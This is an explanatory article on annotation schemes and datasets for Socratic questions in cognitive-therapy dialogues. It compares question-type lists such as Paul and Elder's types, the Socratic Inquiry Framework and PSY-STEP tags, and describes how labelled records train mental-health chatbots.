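# Datasets and annotation schemes for Socratic questions in cognitive-therapy dialogues

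## What a Socratic question is in cognitive therapy, and what a dataset records about it

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a talking therapy that treats distress by changing unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. It is based on the idea that thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, so how people interpret an event shapes how they feel and act. CBT therapists ask many questions, including Socratic questions, which get clients to examine their own beliefs. The name comes from Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates questions people about opinions they take for granted. Researchers who build mental-health chatbots now collect Socratic questions in datasets, usually labelled by what each one asks about, and use them to train and test the chatbots.

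### Questioning an automatic thought

A client says, "My manager hasn't answered my email, so I am going to be fired." The event is the unanswered email. The prediction of being fired is an automatic thought, a quick, often unexamined thought that accompanies a distressing feeling. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes negative automatic thoughts as rapid appraisals that often overgeneralise or leap to catastrophe. In a similar everyday scenario from its experiment, a person suspects rejection when a message stays unanswered longer than expected.

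CBT also names the reasoning errors that recur in such thoughts, which it calls cognitive distortions. The client's sentence contains at least two of them. The client takes silence as proof of what the manager thinks (mind reading) and assumes the worst outcome (catastrophising). The thought could still be true, and a therapist who has heard one sentence cannot know whether this client will lose their job.

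Suppose the therapist starts by asking when the client sent the email and what it was about. The client says they sent it yesterday at four to request two days' leave. The therapist asks what makes losing the job seem likely, and the client mentions two colleagues whom the company let go in the spring. The therapist asks, "Is there anything that doesn't fit?" After some thought, the client remembers that the manager has just assigned them next month's stock count. The therapist then asks, "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" The client says it often takes two days, and longer at the end of the month, which it is now. The therapist repeats all of this back, including the colleagues who were let go, and asks how it fits with the client's original thought. The client replies that they don't know they will be fired, only that they haven't had an answer.

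The therapist never called the thought wrong, and the evidence for it stayed in the summary. Waltman (2020), in *Rethinking How We Teach Socratic Questioning*, gives a practical reason for keeping that evidence: a new thought based only on the evidence against the old one is brittle and may break when it does not fit the client's life.

Much of what therapists say to clients is not Socratic. Some questions only collect facts. Roscoe, Bates and Blackley (2022), in *It was like the unicorn of the therapeutic world*, give the example of asking whether a client takes antidepressants, where yes or no is a complete answer. "When did you send the email?" also only collects a fact. A leading question suggests its own answer: "Isn't your manager probably just busy?" A therapist can also offer a reframe, a more helpful interpretation of the same event, instead of asking a question: "Your manager is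 busy, and a slow reply doesn't mean you're losing your job."

That reframe may well be correct, but clinicians object that the therapist has done the thinking. Waltman calls this "provided discovery", as opposed to guided discovery, the wider process of questioning, listening and summarising through which a client reaches a conclusion. He warns that therapists who give the answer will have to repeat it week after week, because the client does not absorb it. Roscoe and colleagues illustrate the choice with panic attacks. A therapist can tell a client that fainting is unlikely because blood pressure rarely drops during anxiety, or can cover the same physiology by asking what the client thinks has to happen in the body for a person to faint.

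Factual and Socratic questions are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" is worded as a plain factual question, but in the session above it brought up some of the most useful evidence. Someone who saw only the question in a spreadsheet, without the session, would read it as a question about office habits.

### Padesky's account

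Later authors most often start from the account of Socratic questioning that the psychologist Christine Padesky gave in a 1993 address in London. In *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, Padesky (2019) recalls that many cognitive therapists at the time taught the technique as a way to change clients' minds, whereas she argued that its purpose should be to guide discovery.

The 1993 text sets four conditions for Socratic questioning. The client has the knowledge to answer the question. The question draws attention to relevant information outside the client's current focus. The questioning generally moves from the concrete to the more abstract. In the end, the client can use the new information to re-evaluate an earlier conclusion or construct a new idea.

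The question about the manager's usual reply time meets the first two conditions, since the client knew the answer and was not thinking about it. Padesky has a similar case, in which a client says "I looked so weird at the party" but never mentions how anyone reacted, so the therapist asks what other people said. But no single question can move from the concrete to the abstract, and whether the client can rethink a conclusion only becomes clear some turns later. Half of the definition therefore applies to a stretch of conversation, which makes it awkward to label questions one at a time. Padesky made much the same point about the process as a whole, which she soon renamed Socratic dialogue. In her 1993 model, that process also includes listening and summarising.

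Whether a question is Socratic also depends on the therapist's intention. A therapist who is guiding discovery asks out of curiosity, without the ready answer of one who wants to change the client's mind. Copland, in *CPT and the Use of Socratic Dialogue/Questioning*, quotes Padesky's warning about questions that "imply there is one truth the client is missing". On this view, a Socratic question is meant to make clients examine a belief of their own, and the therapist has no set answer for them to find.

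A transcript rarely shows what a therapist intended. "What else could explain the silence?" reads the same whether the therapist is curious or is waiting for the client to say "my manager is busy". The best clue is probably how the therapist responds to an unexpected answer. If the client says, "I did miss two deadlines," a curious therapist will want to hear about the deadlines, while one with a set answer will steer back to the busy manager. A record that ends with the question leaves out both the client's answer and the therapist's response to it.

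### Why clinicians still disagree

Padesky's account is influential, but clinicians have not agreed on it or any other. Carey and Mullan (2004) reviewed the literature in *What Is Socratic Questioning?* and found disagreement about the technique's purpose and components. Ten years later, a conference panel that included Padesky was still discussing how to define Socratic dialogue and whether its purpose is to impart information, correct patients' thoughts or dispute them (Kazantzis, Fairburn and colleagues, *Unresolved issues regarding the research and practice of cognitive behavior therapy*).

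In 2018 Kazantzis led a modified Delphi panel on the subject, which polls experts over several rounds. *Inception of a Discovery* (Kazantzis and Stuckey, 2018) introduced a journal series published that year, which aimed to compile expert opinion on the definition, role and application of Socratic dialogue. Clark and Egan (2018) surveyed 15 expert CBT researchers for *Clarifying the Role of the Socratic Method in CBT*. Some described the method as central to CBT, and others as valuable but not essential.

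These disagreements affect which questions count as Socratic. *The Socratic Method in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Clark and Egan, 2015), an earlier review, cites Beck and Dozois's broad definition of the method as a series of carefully sequenced questions that help to define problems, identify thoughts and beliefs, examine the meaning of events or assess the consequences of thoughts and behaviours. "What went through your mind when you saw there was no reply?" fits this definition because it helps to identify a thought. A narrower definition would exclude it because it does not yet ask the client to examine that thought.

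Chatbot developers sometimes take a more corrective view of cognitive therapy. *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)*, a chatbot study protocol, describes Socratic dialogue as a collaborative way of "identifying and dismantling" unrealistic or unhelpful beliefs. *Adapting the Number of Questions Based on Detected Psychological Distress*, on an animated conversational agent, presents the need to correct negative automatic thoughts as CBT's central principle. An annotator who takes dismantling beliefs as the goal has some reason to label "Isn't your manager probably just busy?" as Socratic, while one who follows Padesky would consider it a clear failure. A labelling guide has to choose between these views, although they are closer in practice than their wording suggests, since the Socrates 2.0 protocol also has the therapist explore the factual support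 for a belief.

Padesky's own usage had also changed by 2019. Padesky was by then proposing that Socratic dialogue is no longer limited to searching for corrective information about beliefs, and offered "How would you like this to be?" among the questions for its last stage. That question would not test a belief if a therapist asked it of the client with the unanswered email.

Two careful annotators, the people who read each item and assign its label, can label the same line differently if they trained under different definitions, even if neither has misread it. Roscoe and colleagues note that the literature often uses "guided discovery" and "Socratic questioning" interchangeably, and suggest treating the questioning as the tool and the discovery as the process. Evidence about which questions help clients might eventually favour one definition, but *The art and science behind socratic questioning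 and guided discovery* (2023), a review, describes the research as scant.

### The parts of a data record

An ideal record would let a reader judge a question much as someone in the room could have. It would have six parts, shown here for the reply-time question from the session above. A turn is everything one speaker says before the other speaks.

| Part of the record | Content in the running example |
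|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | The original thought, the leave request sent yesterday at four, the two colleagues who lost their jobs |
| Client's last turn | The manager has just handed over next month's stock count |
| Therapist's question | "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" |
| Type label | Evidence question: it asks for something that supports or contradicts the thought |
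| Client's reply | Often two days, and longer at the end of the month |
| Outcome | How strongly the client believes the thought, before and after |

The type label makes sense only alongside the earlier conversation, because a reply time is evidence only in relation to the dismissal the client fears. The client's reply shows whether the question brought up anything new. The outcome shows whether the thought weakened at all, which may not happen even after a very good reply.

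Working datasets record less than this. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (2024) describes SocratiQ as about 110,000 pairs of a question and its context, each with a type label. The pairs come from a Reddit forum whose stated purpose is changing views, so the asker is a stranger challenging an opinion that someone posted for debate. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) uses a situation and a negative thought as input, and a Socratic rationale and a positive thought as output. Each record is single-turn, meaning that it contains one client text and one response, with no earlier or later conversation. It also includes the finished reframe, which the client in the session above had to reach alone.

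*The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full list with its dataset, Socratic-QA. Each entry combines the conversation around a client's utterance in an existing counselling dialogue with a new follow-up question, generated from a template, and a label for the questioning method. The instructions for generating questions rule out phrasing such as "you should", which is closer to Padesky's approach than to the idea of dismantling beliefs. But the client was never asked the new question, so the client's next turn in the source dialogue answers a different response and cannot serve as the reply.

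For the outcome, the experiment by Liu and colleagues offers a workable model. Participants rated three statements about the scenario's negative thought, such as "I would believe this thought reflects reality", on a scale from 1 to 7. They then read a feedback text and rated the same statements again. The measure is the later average minus the earlier one:

change in belief = belief after − belief before

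If the client with the unanswered email went from 6 to 4, the change would be −2, which means the belief weakened. The participants were imagining a situation, though, and each read a fixed text, which averaged 121 words in the Socratic condition. The score therefore applies to the whole message and cannot be attributed to any one question in it.

### How records train a chatbot

The simplest use of a record is to train a language model to imitate it. In fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already learned from general text and train it further on a smaller, specialised collection. For each record, they feed in the conversation up to the client's last turn and adjust the model's internal numbers to make the recorded question a more probable continuation. *SleepPathfinder*, a paper on a chatbot that supports CBT for insomnia, describes rewriting SocratiQ as instructions, inputs and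 outputs and fine-tuning a small Llama model on the result. This kind of training has no built-in test of quality, so the model is also trained to copy any leading question that an annotator has let through.

Training can also use preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same client turn, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. For the client with the unanswered email, "What else could explain the silence?" might be the chosen response and "I'm sure your manager is just busy" the rejected one. The labels depend on what the annotator thinks makes a response better, so an annotator who prioritizes reassurance could reverse them.

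Zhang and colleagues create pairs of this kind automatically, scoring two candidate questions on seven weighted criteria that include guidance, empathy and conciseness. They add the higher-scoring question to Socratic-QA and then train their model to imitate it.

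## Question types: evidence, alternatives, feared outcomes and the rest

A question type is a label for what a question asks about. When cognitive therapists test an automatic thought, they ask mainly about the evidence for it, other ways to see the situation, and the outcome the client fears. Several datasets instead take their type labels from lists written for teachers or from the methods of Greek philosophy, so the same question can have quite different labels in different datasets.

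### Evidence questions

An evidence question asks what supports or contradicts a thought. For the client with the unanswered email, a clear example is "Why do you think you'll be fired?" The client has to look for grounds and may find good ones. *ODRA* (2026), a paper on generating artificial therapy sessions, takes its list of techniques from CACTUS, an earlier set of synthetic dialogues (conversations written wholly or partly by a language model). In that list, evidence-based questioning covers both supporting and contradicting evidence, so a therapist who asks only for contradicting evidence is using only half of the technique.

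"How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" is a borderline evidence question. In the session described earlier, the answer weakened the client's thought, but the therapist had already picked out the fact that mattered and the client only had to supply it. Some definitions would exclude the question for that reason. *PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026), a synthetic counselling dataset, analyses counsellors' turns using a set of tags, including an evidence tag for questions that ask the client to identify the evidence. A looser rule would admit any question whose answer could make the thought more or less likely to be true. That rule seems closer to what therapists do, but it only works if the annotator knows which thought the therapist is testing.

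### Alternative questions

A therapist uses an alternative question to ask for another explanation or point of view. If a manager hasn't replied to a client's leave request, the therapist might ask, "What else could explain the silence?" The manager might be away, or might need someone else to approve the leave. The client can list such explanations without giving up their original one.

"What would you say to a colleague who had this thought?" is harder to classify. It moves the client to another point of view and fits the definition in *ODRA*, where clients consider how others might think in similar situations. But the client could reply with an explanation ("they're probably busy"), evidence ("they've just given you the stock count") or comfort ("try not to worry"). The Foundation for Critical Thinking's *Questions for Socratic Dialogue*, a card of sample discussion questions, lists almost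 the same question under reasons and evidence.

A therapist can also supply the alternative in a leading question, such as "Could your manager just be busy?" *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) uses one category, "reframe", for both offering and inviting an alternative interpretation. This may do little harm in the paper, which uses its categories to model how a simulated client expects to experience each counsellor move. In a dataset of Socratic questions, however, open and leading questions would get the same label, and a chatbot trained on those labels would not learn from them to prefer open questions.

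### Decatastrophising questions

A decatastrophising question is about how likely or how bad a feared outcome is, and how the client would cope with it. A single question seldom covers all of this. "How likely is it that you'll be fired?" is about likelihood, and "If you did lose the job, what would you do first?" is about coping. Both are clear cases, since the definition in *ODRA* includes both parts. Coping matters most when the fear is realistic. This client's company let two people go in the spring, so the risk may be well above zero.

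"What is the worst that could happen?" is a borderline decatastrophising question, although therapy worksheets often include it. On its own, it prompts the client to describe a catastrophe without weighing it or planning for it. For example, a client who has already said "fired" may add losing the flat. The questions that follow are what make it decatastrophising. On a teaching slide called *Questioning Automatic Thoughts*, these are whether the person could live through the worst outcome, what the best outcome would be, and what is most realistic.

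Lee and colleagues give a fuller order in a plan for a client who feels inferior to other pianists. The counsellor asks about the worst case, explores the client's fears and doubts, and evaluates how probable the scenario is, then discusses the evidence, past successes and strengths, and finally a plan for coping. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model that scored the candidate plans, preferred this one to a plan that opened by restating the client's belief. In another example, with a client anxious about money, the model chose a question about specific fears over one about the worst outcome. Lee and colleagues explain that the chosen question brings out concrete fears without escalating to catastrophic outcomes. Asking about the worst case can therefore suit one conversation but not another, even though the type label would be the same in both.

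### Paul and Elder's types

The most widely reused list in this area comes from Richard Paul and Linda Elder, who wrote about critical thinking in education. Ang, Gollapalli and Ng (2023), in *Socratic Question Generation*, adopted five of their types for SocratiQ, the large collection of forum questions. Here are the five, with sample wordings adapted to the client with the unanswered email:

- **Clarification** probes what is ambiguous in a thought: "What do you mean by 'fired'?"
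- **Assumptions** probes what lies behind a thought: "Why do you assume that silence means dismissal?"
- **Reasons and evidence** probes the justification for a thought: "How do you know that you'll be fired?"
- **Implications and consequences** probes what follows from a thought: "If you lose the job, what is likely to happen as a result?"
- **Alternative viewpoints** probes other possible views: "What else should we consider about the delay?"

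Ang and colleagues added a sixth class, "others", for questions that fit none of these, including rhetorical, irrelevant and illogical ones.

*Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting*, which introduced a method called SocraticReframe, has the same five types but a different sixth one, the question about the question, such as "Why do you think I asked this?" The language model GPT-4 wrote the questions and assigned their types. In one published example, the client has no job and feels like a failure. One generated question suggests that the client's worth might depend on who they are and not on having work. GPT-4 labelled it as a question about the question, but it offers the client a finished reframe and doesn't refer to any other question. It fits none of the six types, and the list has no "others" class for it.

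Both datasets shortened the educational material they started from. Paul and Elder (2016), in *The Thinker's Guide to the Art of Socratic Questioning*, sort questions by eight parts of thinking: purposes, questions, information, inferences, concepts, assumptions, implications and points of view. Clarification is not one of the eight, but clarity appears in a second list, of standards for judging reasoning, which also includes precision and accuracy. The Foundation for Critical Thinking card, an excerpt from their guide, has nine headings. Both datasets omit one of them, inferences and interpretations, whose sample questions include "How are you interpreting her behavior? Is there another possible interpretation?" Cognitive therapists would probably have used this heading most, because an automatic thought is an interpretation of an event.

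The card also shows how much the headings overlap. "What is an alternative?" appears under both viewpoints and implications. "Why do you say that?" is listed under clarification, but "Why did you say that?" is under reasons and evidence. This overlap doesn't matter to a teacher looking for something to ask, and Paul and Elder say that the spirit of Socratic questioning matters more than the letter. But it makes the task harder for the SocratiQ annotators, who had to choose exactly one type for each question.

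### Five methods and their triggers

Zhang and colleagues classify questions by method of reasoning instead of subject. Their Socratic Inquiry Framework is a planning component that chooses a method before the chatbot writes its response. The methods include elenchus, the cross-examination of a claim, and maieutics (from the Greek for midwifery), which means helping people bring out ideas of their own. Others are dialectics, which means setting opposing ideas against each other, and counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would follow if things were different.

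To label examples, Zhang and colleagues wrote an instruction for a language model that gives each method a trigger and a goal:

| Method | Trigger | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Absolute words such as "always" or "completely" | A baseline |
| Elenchus | A cognitive distortion, such as all-or-nothing thinking or catastrophising | The core belief |
| Maieutics | Signs of uncertainty, such as "maybe" or "possibly" | Alternatives |
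| Dialectics | Contradictory evidence | Cognitive conflict |
| Counterfactual reasoning | A conditional, such as "If … what then?" | Reality testing |

The planner itself can also choose a sixth class, "other", which the instruction does not offer.

Most of these triggers are features of an utterance, but it is unclear whether the client's or the counsellor's utterance counts. The model is instructed to judge only the last utterance and is given the counselling strategy behind it, which suggests the counsellor's. Yet distortions and hesitations mostly occur in clients' speech. If the client's words count, then "My manager hasn't answered my email, so I am going to be fired" contains catastrophising, and every question asked in reply is labelled elenchus, whether it concerns evidence, alternatives or coping. If the counsellor's words count, "Does a late reply always mean bad news?" is labelled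 a definition question because it contains "always", although the counsellor isn't asking for a definition.

In one published example of this problem, a client avoids phone calls from a critical father and feels anxious at the thought of talking to him. The counsellor recommends that the client repeat, often and firmly, that panic is uncomfortable but not so bad. This is advice, and the record lists its strategy as affirmation and comfort, but its Socratic label is "Definition method". The counsellor asked no question, though the label may come from the client's "whenever", which is close to an absolute. The instruction allows such cases, since it lists advice among the strategies for dialectics and self-disclosure among those for counterfactual reasoning.

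The system's choices of method are also hard to follow. In a demonstration with a client who cannot refuse colleagues' requests, it picked dialectics and then asked what refusing others means, which looks like a request for a definition. In the next exchange it picked elenchus and asked the client to look at the situation from another perspective, although alternatives are supposed to be the goal of maieutics.

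Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the method from the conversation, and it matched the label 48.5% of the time. The same kind of model predicted the broader counselling strategy correctly 72.1% of the time. Two other models scored 46.3% and 45.9% on the methods, so changing the model made little difference, and the researchers attributed the limit more to the dataset than to the model. Inconsistent labels would have this effect, because a classifier cannot reliably learn to tell methods apart when similar examples have different labels.

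### Type, function and structure

Clinicians have instead tried describing each question in more than one way. James and Morse (2007), in *The use of questions in cognitive behaviour therapy*, distinguish a question's type, its function and its structure, which concerns the process of questioning it belongs to. "What is the worst that could happen?" shows why one label might not be enough. By type, it is an open question about an outcome. Its function might be to bring out an unspoken fear or to let the client hear how far-fetched the fear sounds. In structure, it might stand alone or begin a series of questions that leads to a coping plan.

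James and Morse tested 25 trainees studying for a diploma in cognitive therapy or a doctorate in clinical psychology. The trainees were best at recognising what questions were for, but poor overall at identifying the elements of questioning. James and Morse pointed to a lack of terms for breaking therapeutic dialogue into its parts. Two years later, *The Science and Art of Asking Questions in Cognitive Therapy* (James, Morse and Howarth, 2009) brought together the main types of question from the literature and examined how characteristics of the client and therapist may affect the questioning. It described asking questions as a complex skill that training neglects.

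The trainees' result is awkward for dataset builders because most question datasets record type, which was not what the trainees found easiest. The trainees also had professional training, whereas SocratiQ was labelled by crowdworkers who had passed a short qualification test. The two groups used different labels, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that clinical types would need careful definitions and practice examples.

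### The same eight questions under every list

Before comparing the lists, it helps to have one that comes directly from therapy. Lee and colleagues use ten question tags:

| Tag | What the counsellor asks the client to do |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Identify what supports or contradicts the thought |
| Alternative | Consider another perspective |
| Worst scenario | Say what the worst feared outcome is |
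| Utility | Judge how helpful the thought is in real life |
| Advantage | Name the benefits of keeping a thought or behaviour |
| Disadvantage | Name its costs |
| Reality | Check the thought against observable facts |
| Continuum | Place an experience between two extremes |
| Wish | Replace a rigid or idealised wish with an attainable one |
| Identify | Identify concrete problems and explore systematic steps |

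Six further tags cover reflections, where the counsellor mirrors or reinterprets what the client has said, so annotators do not have to label such statements as questions.

The next table applies each list's published wording to eight questions for the client with the unanswered email. SocratiQ and SocraticReframe share a column because they differ only in their sixth class. Labels in the Framework column are based on a trigger in the therapist's words if there is one, and otherwise on the nearest goal. The last column describes each question's function in plain words because James and Morse found no settled terms for it. It leaves out structure, which nobody can identify from an isolated question.

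| Question | Therapy type | Paul and Elder's types | Socratic Inquiry Framework | PSY-STEP tag | Likely function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why do you think you'll be fired?" | Evidence | Reasons and evidence | Elenchus | Evidence | Find the grounds for the prediction |
| "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" | Evidence (borderline) | Reasons and evidence, or "others" in SocratiQ | Other | Reality | Bring in a relevant fact |
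| "What else could explain the silence?" | Alternative | Alternative viewpoints | Maieutics | Alternative | Widen the range of explanations |
| "What would you say to a colleague who had this thought?" | Alternative (borderline) | Alternative viewpoints | Maieutics | Alternative | Create some distance from the thought |
| "How likely is it that you'll be fired?" | Decatastrophising | Implications | Counterfactual reasoning | Reality | Estimate the risk |
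| "What is the worst that could happen?" | Decatastrophising (borderline) | Implications | Elenchus | Worst scenario | Put the fear into words |
| "If you did lose the job, what would you do first?" | Decatastrophising | Implications | Counterfactual reasoning | Identify | Prepare to cope |
| "Does a late reply always mean bad news?" | Evidence | Assumptions | Definition | Reality | Test a general rule |

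The labels are most consistent for questions about alternatives. "What else could explain the silence?" gets much the same label in every list, if maieutics counts as a label for alternatives. Labels for evidence questions vary more. When the therapist asks directly for grounds, the label is evidence in two of the lists and elenchus in the Framework, but the other two evidence questions get a wider mix of labels. One of them is "Does a late reply always mean bad news?" The Foundation for Critical Thinking card has "Is it always the case?" under assumptions, while in the Framework the word "always" triggers the definition label. A therapist would probably not care which label applied, and would want to know whether the client remembered a late reply that turned out to be harmless.

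The gap is largest for feared outcomes. Paul and Elder's list has no class for decatastrophising, so "What is the worst that could happen?" falls under implications, together with the questions about likelihood and coping. This makes sense because their subject is reasoning, where a consequence is something that follows from a claim. The card also has a good likelihood question under implications: "Would that necessarily happen or only probably happen?"

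But the heading also covers questions that a therapist would handle with care. Another of the card's implication questions asks what else would result if a certain thing happened. This is a fair way to test a position in a debate. Ang and colleagues illustrate the type by asking someone who opposes eating meat what will happen if people continue killing animals for food. But when a client expects to be fired, the same kind of question ("And if you're fired, what else will happen?") prompts them to predict another disaster.

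This matters for training because the type label can steer what a chatbot writes. Ang and colleagues trained some of their models with the type as part of the input, so a user can request an implications question about a given text. These models can't distinguish a request for a coping question from a request for further consequences, because both use the same label. The forum posts used for training also mostly concern topics such as taxes, abortion and politics, which don't call for coping questions.

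A list drawn from therapy does not necessarily solve this. The PSY-STEP tags include one for the worst scenario but none for likelihood or coping, so the two clearest decatastrophising questions in the table fall under "reality" and "identify". Lee and colleagues' list of strategies includes decatastrophising, which covers both likelihood and coping. But a strategy spans many turns and a tag applies to one, so the idea is lost when single turns are tagged. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* puts ratings of likelihood in the same category as ratings of belief and emotion. That category records that the answer is a number but gives little indication of why the therapist asked for it.

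### Choosing between broad lists and therapy lists

One practical advantage of broad educational lists is coverage. Only about 1% of the questions that people labelled for SocratiQ fell into "others". That figure somewhat overstates the list's coverage, because Ang and colleagues picked the questions partly by searching for typical wordings of each type, and all of them came from a debating forum. In therapy, a much larger share would presumably fall into "others", including questions about sleep or medication.

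The second is that the labels are easy to assign. The best classifier that Ang and colleagues trained to predict the type reached a macro F1 of 0.905, where 1 is perfect and rare types count as much as common ones. With the question alone, scores fell by only 1 to 8%. With the context alone, a basic version of the classifier scored only 0.185. The wording of a question is nearly enough to determine its type, so a research team can use a classifier to label 110,000 questions after paying people to label a few thousand.

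That convenience has a drawback in therapy, where the wording often does not settle what a question is about. A label that a program can assign from the question alone will tend to miss cases like the one about the manager's usual reply time. Such cases may well be common, since good therapists often ask for small facts. The low score for the Framework's methods should not count in favour of Paul and Elder's list, because the two teams used different languages and different kinds of text, and a label can be easy to predict without being useful to a clinician.

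Labels from therapy are harder to apply but more useful to clinicians. Lee and colleagues used their tags to compare several chatbots in conversations with simulated clients. About 76% of GPT-4o's questions were tagged "identify", and only about 8% each were tagged "evidence" and "alternative". For the final version of their own chatbot, evidence questions were the largest group at about 24%, ahead of "identify" at 16%. A supervisor would see at once from these figures that GPT-4o mostly asked about the client's problems and seldom tested a thought.

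A varied mix of question types does not guarantee good therapy. Lee and colleagues also trained a version of CAMEL, their chatbot based on the CACTUS dialogues, without its planning component. This version used a slightly more varied mix of questions and reflections than CAMEL, with a diversity score of 1.93 against 1.88, but it scored only 3.15 out of 6 for its choice of therapeutic strategy, against 4.49 for CAMEL. GPT-4o both played the clients and did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve caution. The gap is still large enough to suggest that timing matters, which type labels do not record.

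In *Constructive questions*, a dissertation on how questions work in psychotherapy, McGee (1999) makes the more basic objection that all such lists take questions out of context and so obscure how they function between two people. Many questions that seem to ask for information also introduce assumptions, which become common ground. A client who answers "What else could explain the silence?" has accepted, for the moment, that the manager's silence may have another cause. This may be much of why the question works, and it is also uncomfortably close to what a leading question does. The labels in the table would not record such assumptions.

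McGee's objection is a reason to keep the conversation along with the label, but the choice of list still matters. For a chatbot that will talk to anxious people, a list from therapy looks like a better starting point than Paul and Elder's, provided that it separates likelihood, severity and coping and has an "other" class for questions that do not fit. Most of its labels can later be converted into Paul and Elder's, since all three kinds of feared-outcome question become "implications". Converting in the other direction would require rereading the questions, because "implications" covers both asking the client to plan for losing the job and asking them to imagine what would go wrong next.

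## Labelling what a question does, and choosing the unit to label

A type label records what a question asks about, but not why the therapist asks it. For example, a therapist can ask "What makes you think so?" for different reasons. If the client with the unanswered email guesses that the manager is on holiday, the therapist probably just wants to know. If the client says, "I am going to be fired," the therapist is inviting the client to test the thought. If the therapist has just listed the stock count and the manager's usual delays, and the client still expects to be fired, the therapist may be pressing the client to give in.

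A functional label describes what a therapist's turn does in the therapy, regardless of its grammatical form. Such labels can separate some of these cases, but annotators need to read more than the question to assign them. Dataset builders also have to decide whether each label covers an utterance, a turn, a passage or a whole session.

### Form and function

*Measuring Verbal Psychotherapeutic Techniques* (Gumz, Treese and colleagues, 2015) reviews 34 measures that researchers use to classify what therapists say. It distinguishes features that a rater can observe directly, such as whether a turn is a closed question, which period of the client's life it concerns and what topic it raises, from latent features that the rater has to infer, such as what the therapist means by it. The review left out measures that deal only with latent features, and so mostly avoided the kind of inference that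 functional labels depend on. Even so, only two of the 34 measures reached the highest psychometric standards.

An utterance's grammatical form can be a misleading guide to its purpose, although labelling by form alone would be easier. "Tell me what supports that thought" is grammatically an instruction but functions as an evidence question. "Isn't your manager probably just busy?" is grammatically a question, but the therapist is mostly making a statement. William Stiles's Verbal Response Modes, a coding system from the 1970s, gives each utterance one code for grammatical form and another for intent. A mismatch between the two would flag the question about the manager as possibly leading, and a dataset needs both codes to show that mismatch.

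### Ten therapeutic moves

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) presents an unusually detailed scheme that sorts therapists' turns by function into ten "moves". The researchers, most of whom work at the digital health company Sword Health, wanted to compare how language models and human clinicians conduct therapy. They based their categories on MULTI-60, an inventory of 60 plainly worded descriptions of what therapists do, drawn from several schools of therapy. Raters normally use it to record how typical each item was of a whole session. The researchers worked with licensed psychologists to group items from it into categories that would fit a single turn.

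Here are the ten moves, with examples for the client with the unanswered email:

| Move | What the therapist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process alignment | Adjusts the pace or fit of the therapy, or repairs a strain | "I think I rushed you there. How was that for you?" |
| Goal setting | Chooses with the client what to work on | "Shall we start with the email or with your sleep?" |
| Inquiry | Seeks information or a deeper understanding | "When did you send the email?" |
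| Shared understanding | Reflects, validates or summarises without adding an explanation | "You've had no answer, and it's frightening." |
| Support change | Strengthens hope, readiness or confidence | "You got through last night without checking your phone." |
| Interpret | Offers a hypothesis about a meaning or pattern | "I wonder if silence feels like rejection to you." |
| Challenge | Examines a belief, an assumption or a contradiction | "What supports the idea that you'll be fired, and what goes against it?" |
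| Psychoeducation | Explains how something works | "Anxiety makes people notice threats first." |
| Action planning | Works out a concrete next step | "Could you ask about the leave tomorrow morning?" |
| Skill building | Teaches or practises a skill during the session | "Let's rehearse it. I'll be your manager." |

An eleventh label, "no defined move", is for turns such as greetings and scheduling, and annotators cannot combine it with the others. They can combine the ten moves, since a turn often serves two purposes. For example, "You've had no answer, and it's frightening. When did you send the email?" gets both the shared understanding and inquiry labels. Baldo and colleagues expect most turns to need one label and very few to need three, and they ask annotators to prefer fewer when in doubt.

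Five licensed US psychologists, each with more than six years of independent practice, labelled 2,620 therapist turns with this scheme. Of these, 868 came from 19 human transcripts in a published collection of therapy sessions and training demonstrations. The rest came from 36 conversations in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the therapist and another model played the client. Before starting, the psychologists labelled a practice transcript, received feedback on their mistakes and worked through a second transcript. They labelled at most the first 60 therapist turns of each conversation, so they did not label the end of the longest sessions, where therapists often sum up.

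### How the manual separates inquiry from challenge

The manual has annotators check for the moves in a fixed order and add each one that is clearly present. They first set aside administrative turns, then look for process alignment, goal setting, action planning, psychoeducation, skill building, challenge, interpretation, support for change and shared understanding. The last move is inquiry, for turns that mainly seek information.

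"What supports the idea that you'll be fired, and what goes against it?" matches none of the early checks and is labelled challenge because it tests a belief. The manual lists almost the same question as an example of challenge. "When did you send the email?" matches none of the checks before inquiry. The manual's tie-break rules support this order, since they rank function above both tone and syntax and warn against choosing inquiry just because a turn is a question.

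Baldo and colleagues exclude criticism and argument from their definition of "challenge", although the word sounds confrontational. The label draws on MULTI-60 items that include looking for evidence for or against a belief, considering explanations other than the first that came to mind, and seeing a problem from a different perspective. Most evidence questions and alternative questions therefore fall under "challenge", and it is the obvious label to search for when looking for Socratic questions in therapy transcripts.

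It would also turn up questions that are not Socratic. "What makes you think so?" is labelled inquiry when it only asks why the client believes the manager is on holiday, and challenge when it tests the fear of dismissal. It is still labelled challenge when the therapist uses it to make the client give in. Baldo and colleagues advise therapists not to push clients into accepting the clinician's view, but annotators have no separate label for questions that do this. The manual even describes some challenges as "directional" questions, a term that could cover leading questions as well as open ones.

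"How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" raises a different problem. The answer helped the client to doubt the thought, but annotators label the question "inquiry" because they have to give a move's label to the turn that performs it, not to the earlier turns that build towards it. In the session described at the start, the "challenge" label goes to the therapist's final question, about how all the facts fit with the original thought.

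The manual treats skill building differently. If a therapist spends six turns introducing and rehearsing a conversation with the manager, all six can get the skill-building label. But six turns of gathering evidence don't all get the challenge label, so careful Socratic work can look like a long run of inquiry with one challenge at the end.

### The automatic labeller's narrower rules

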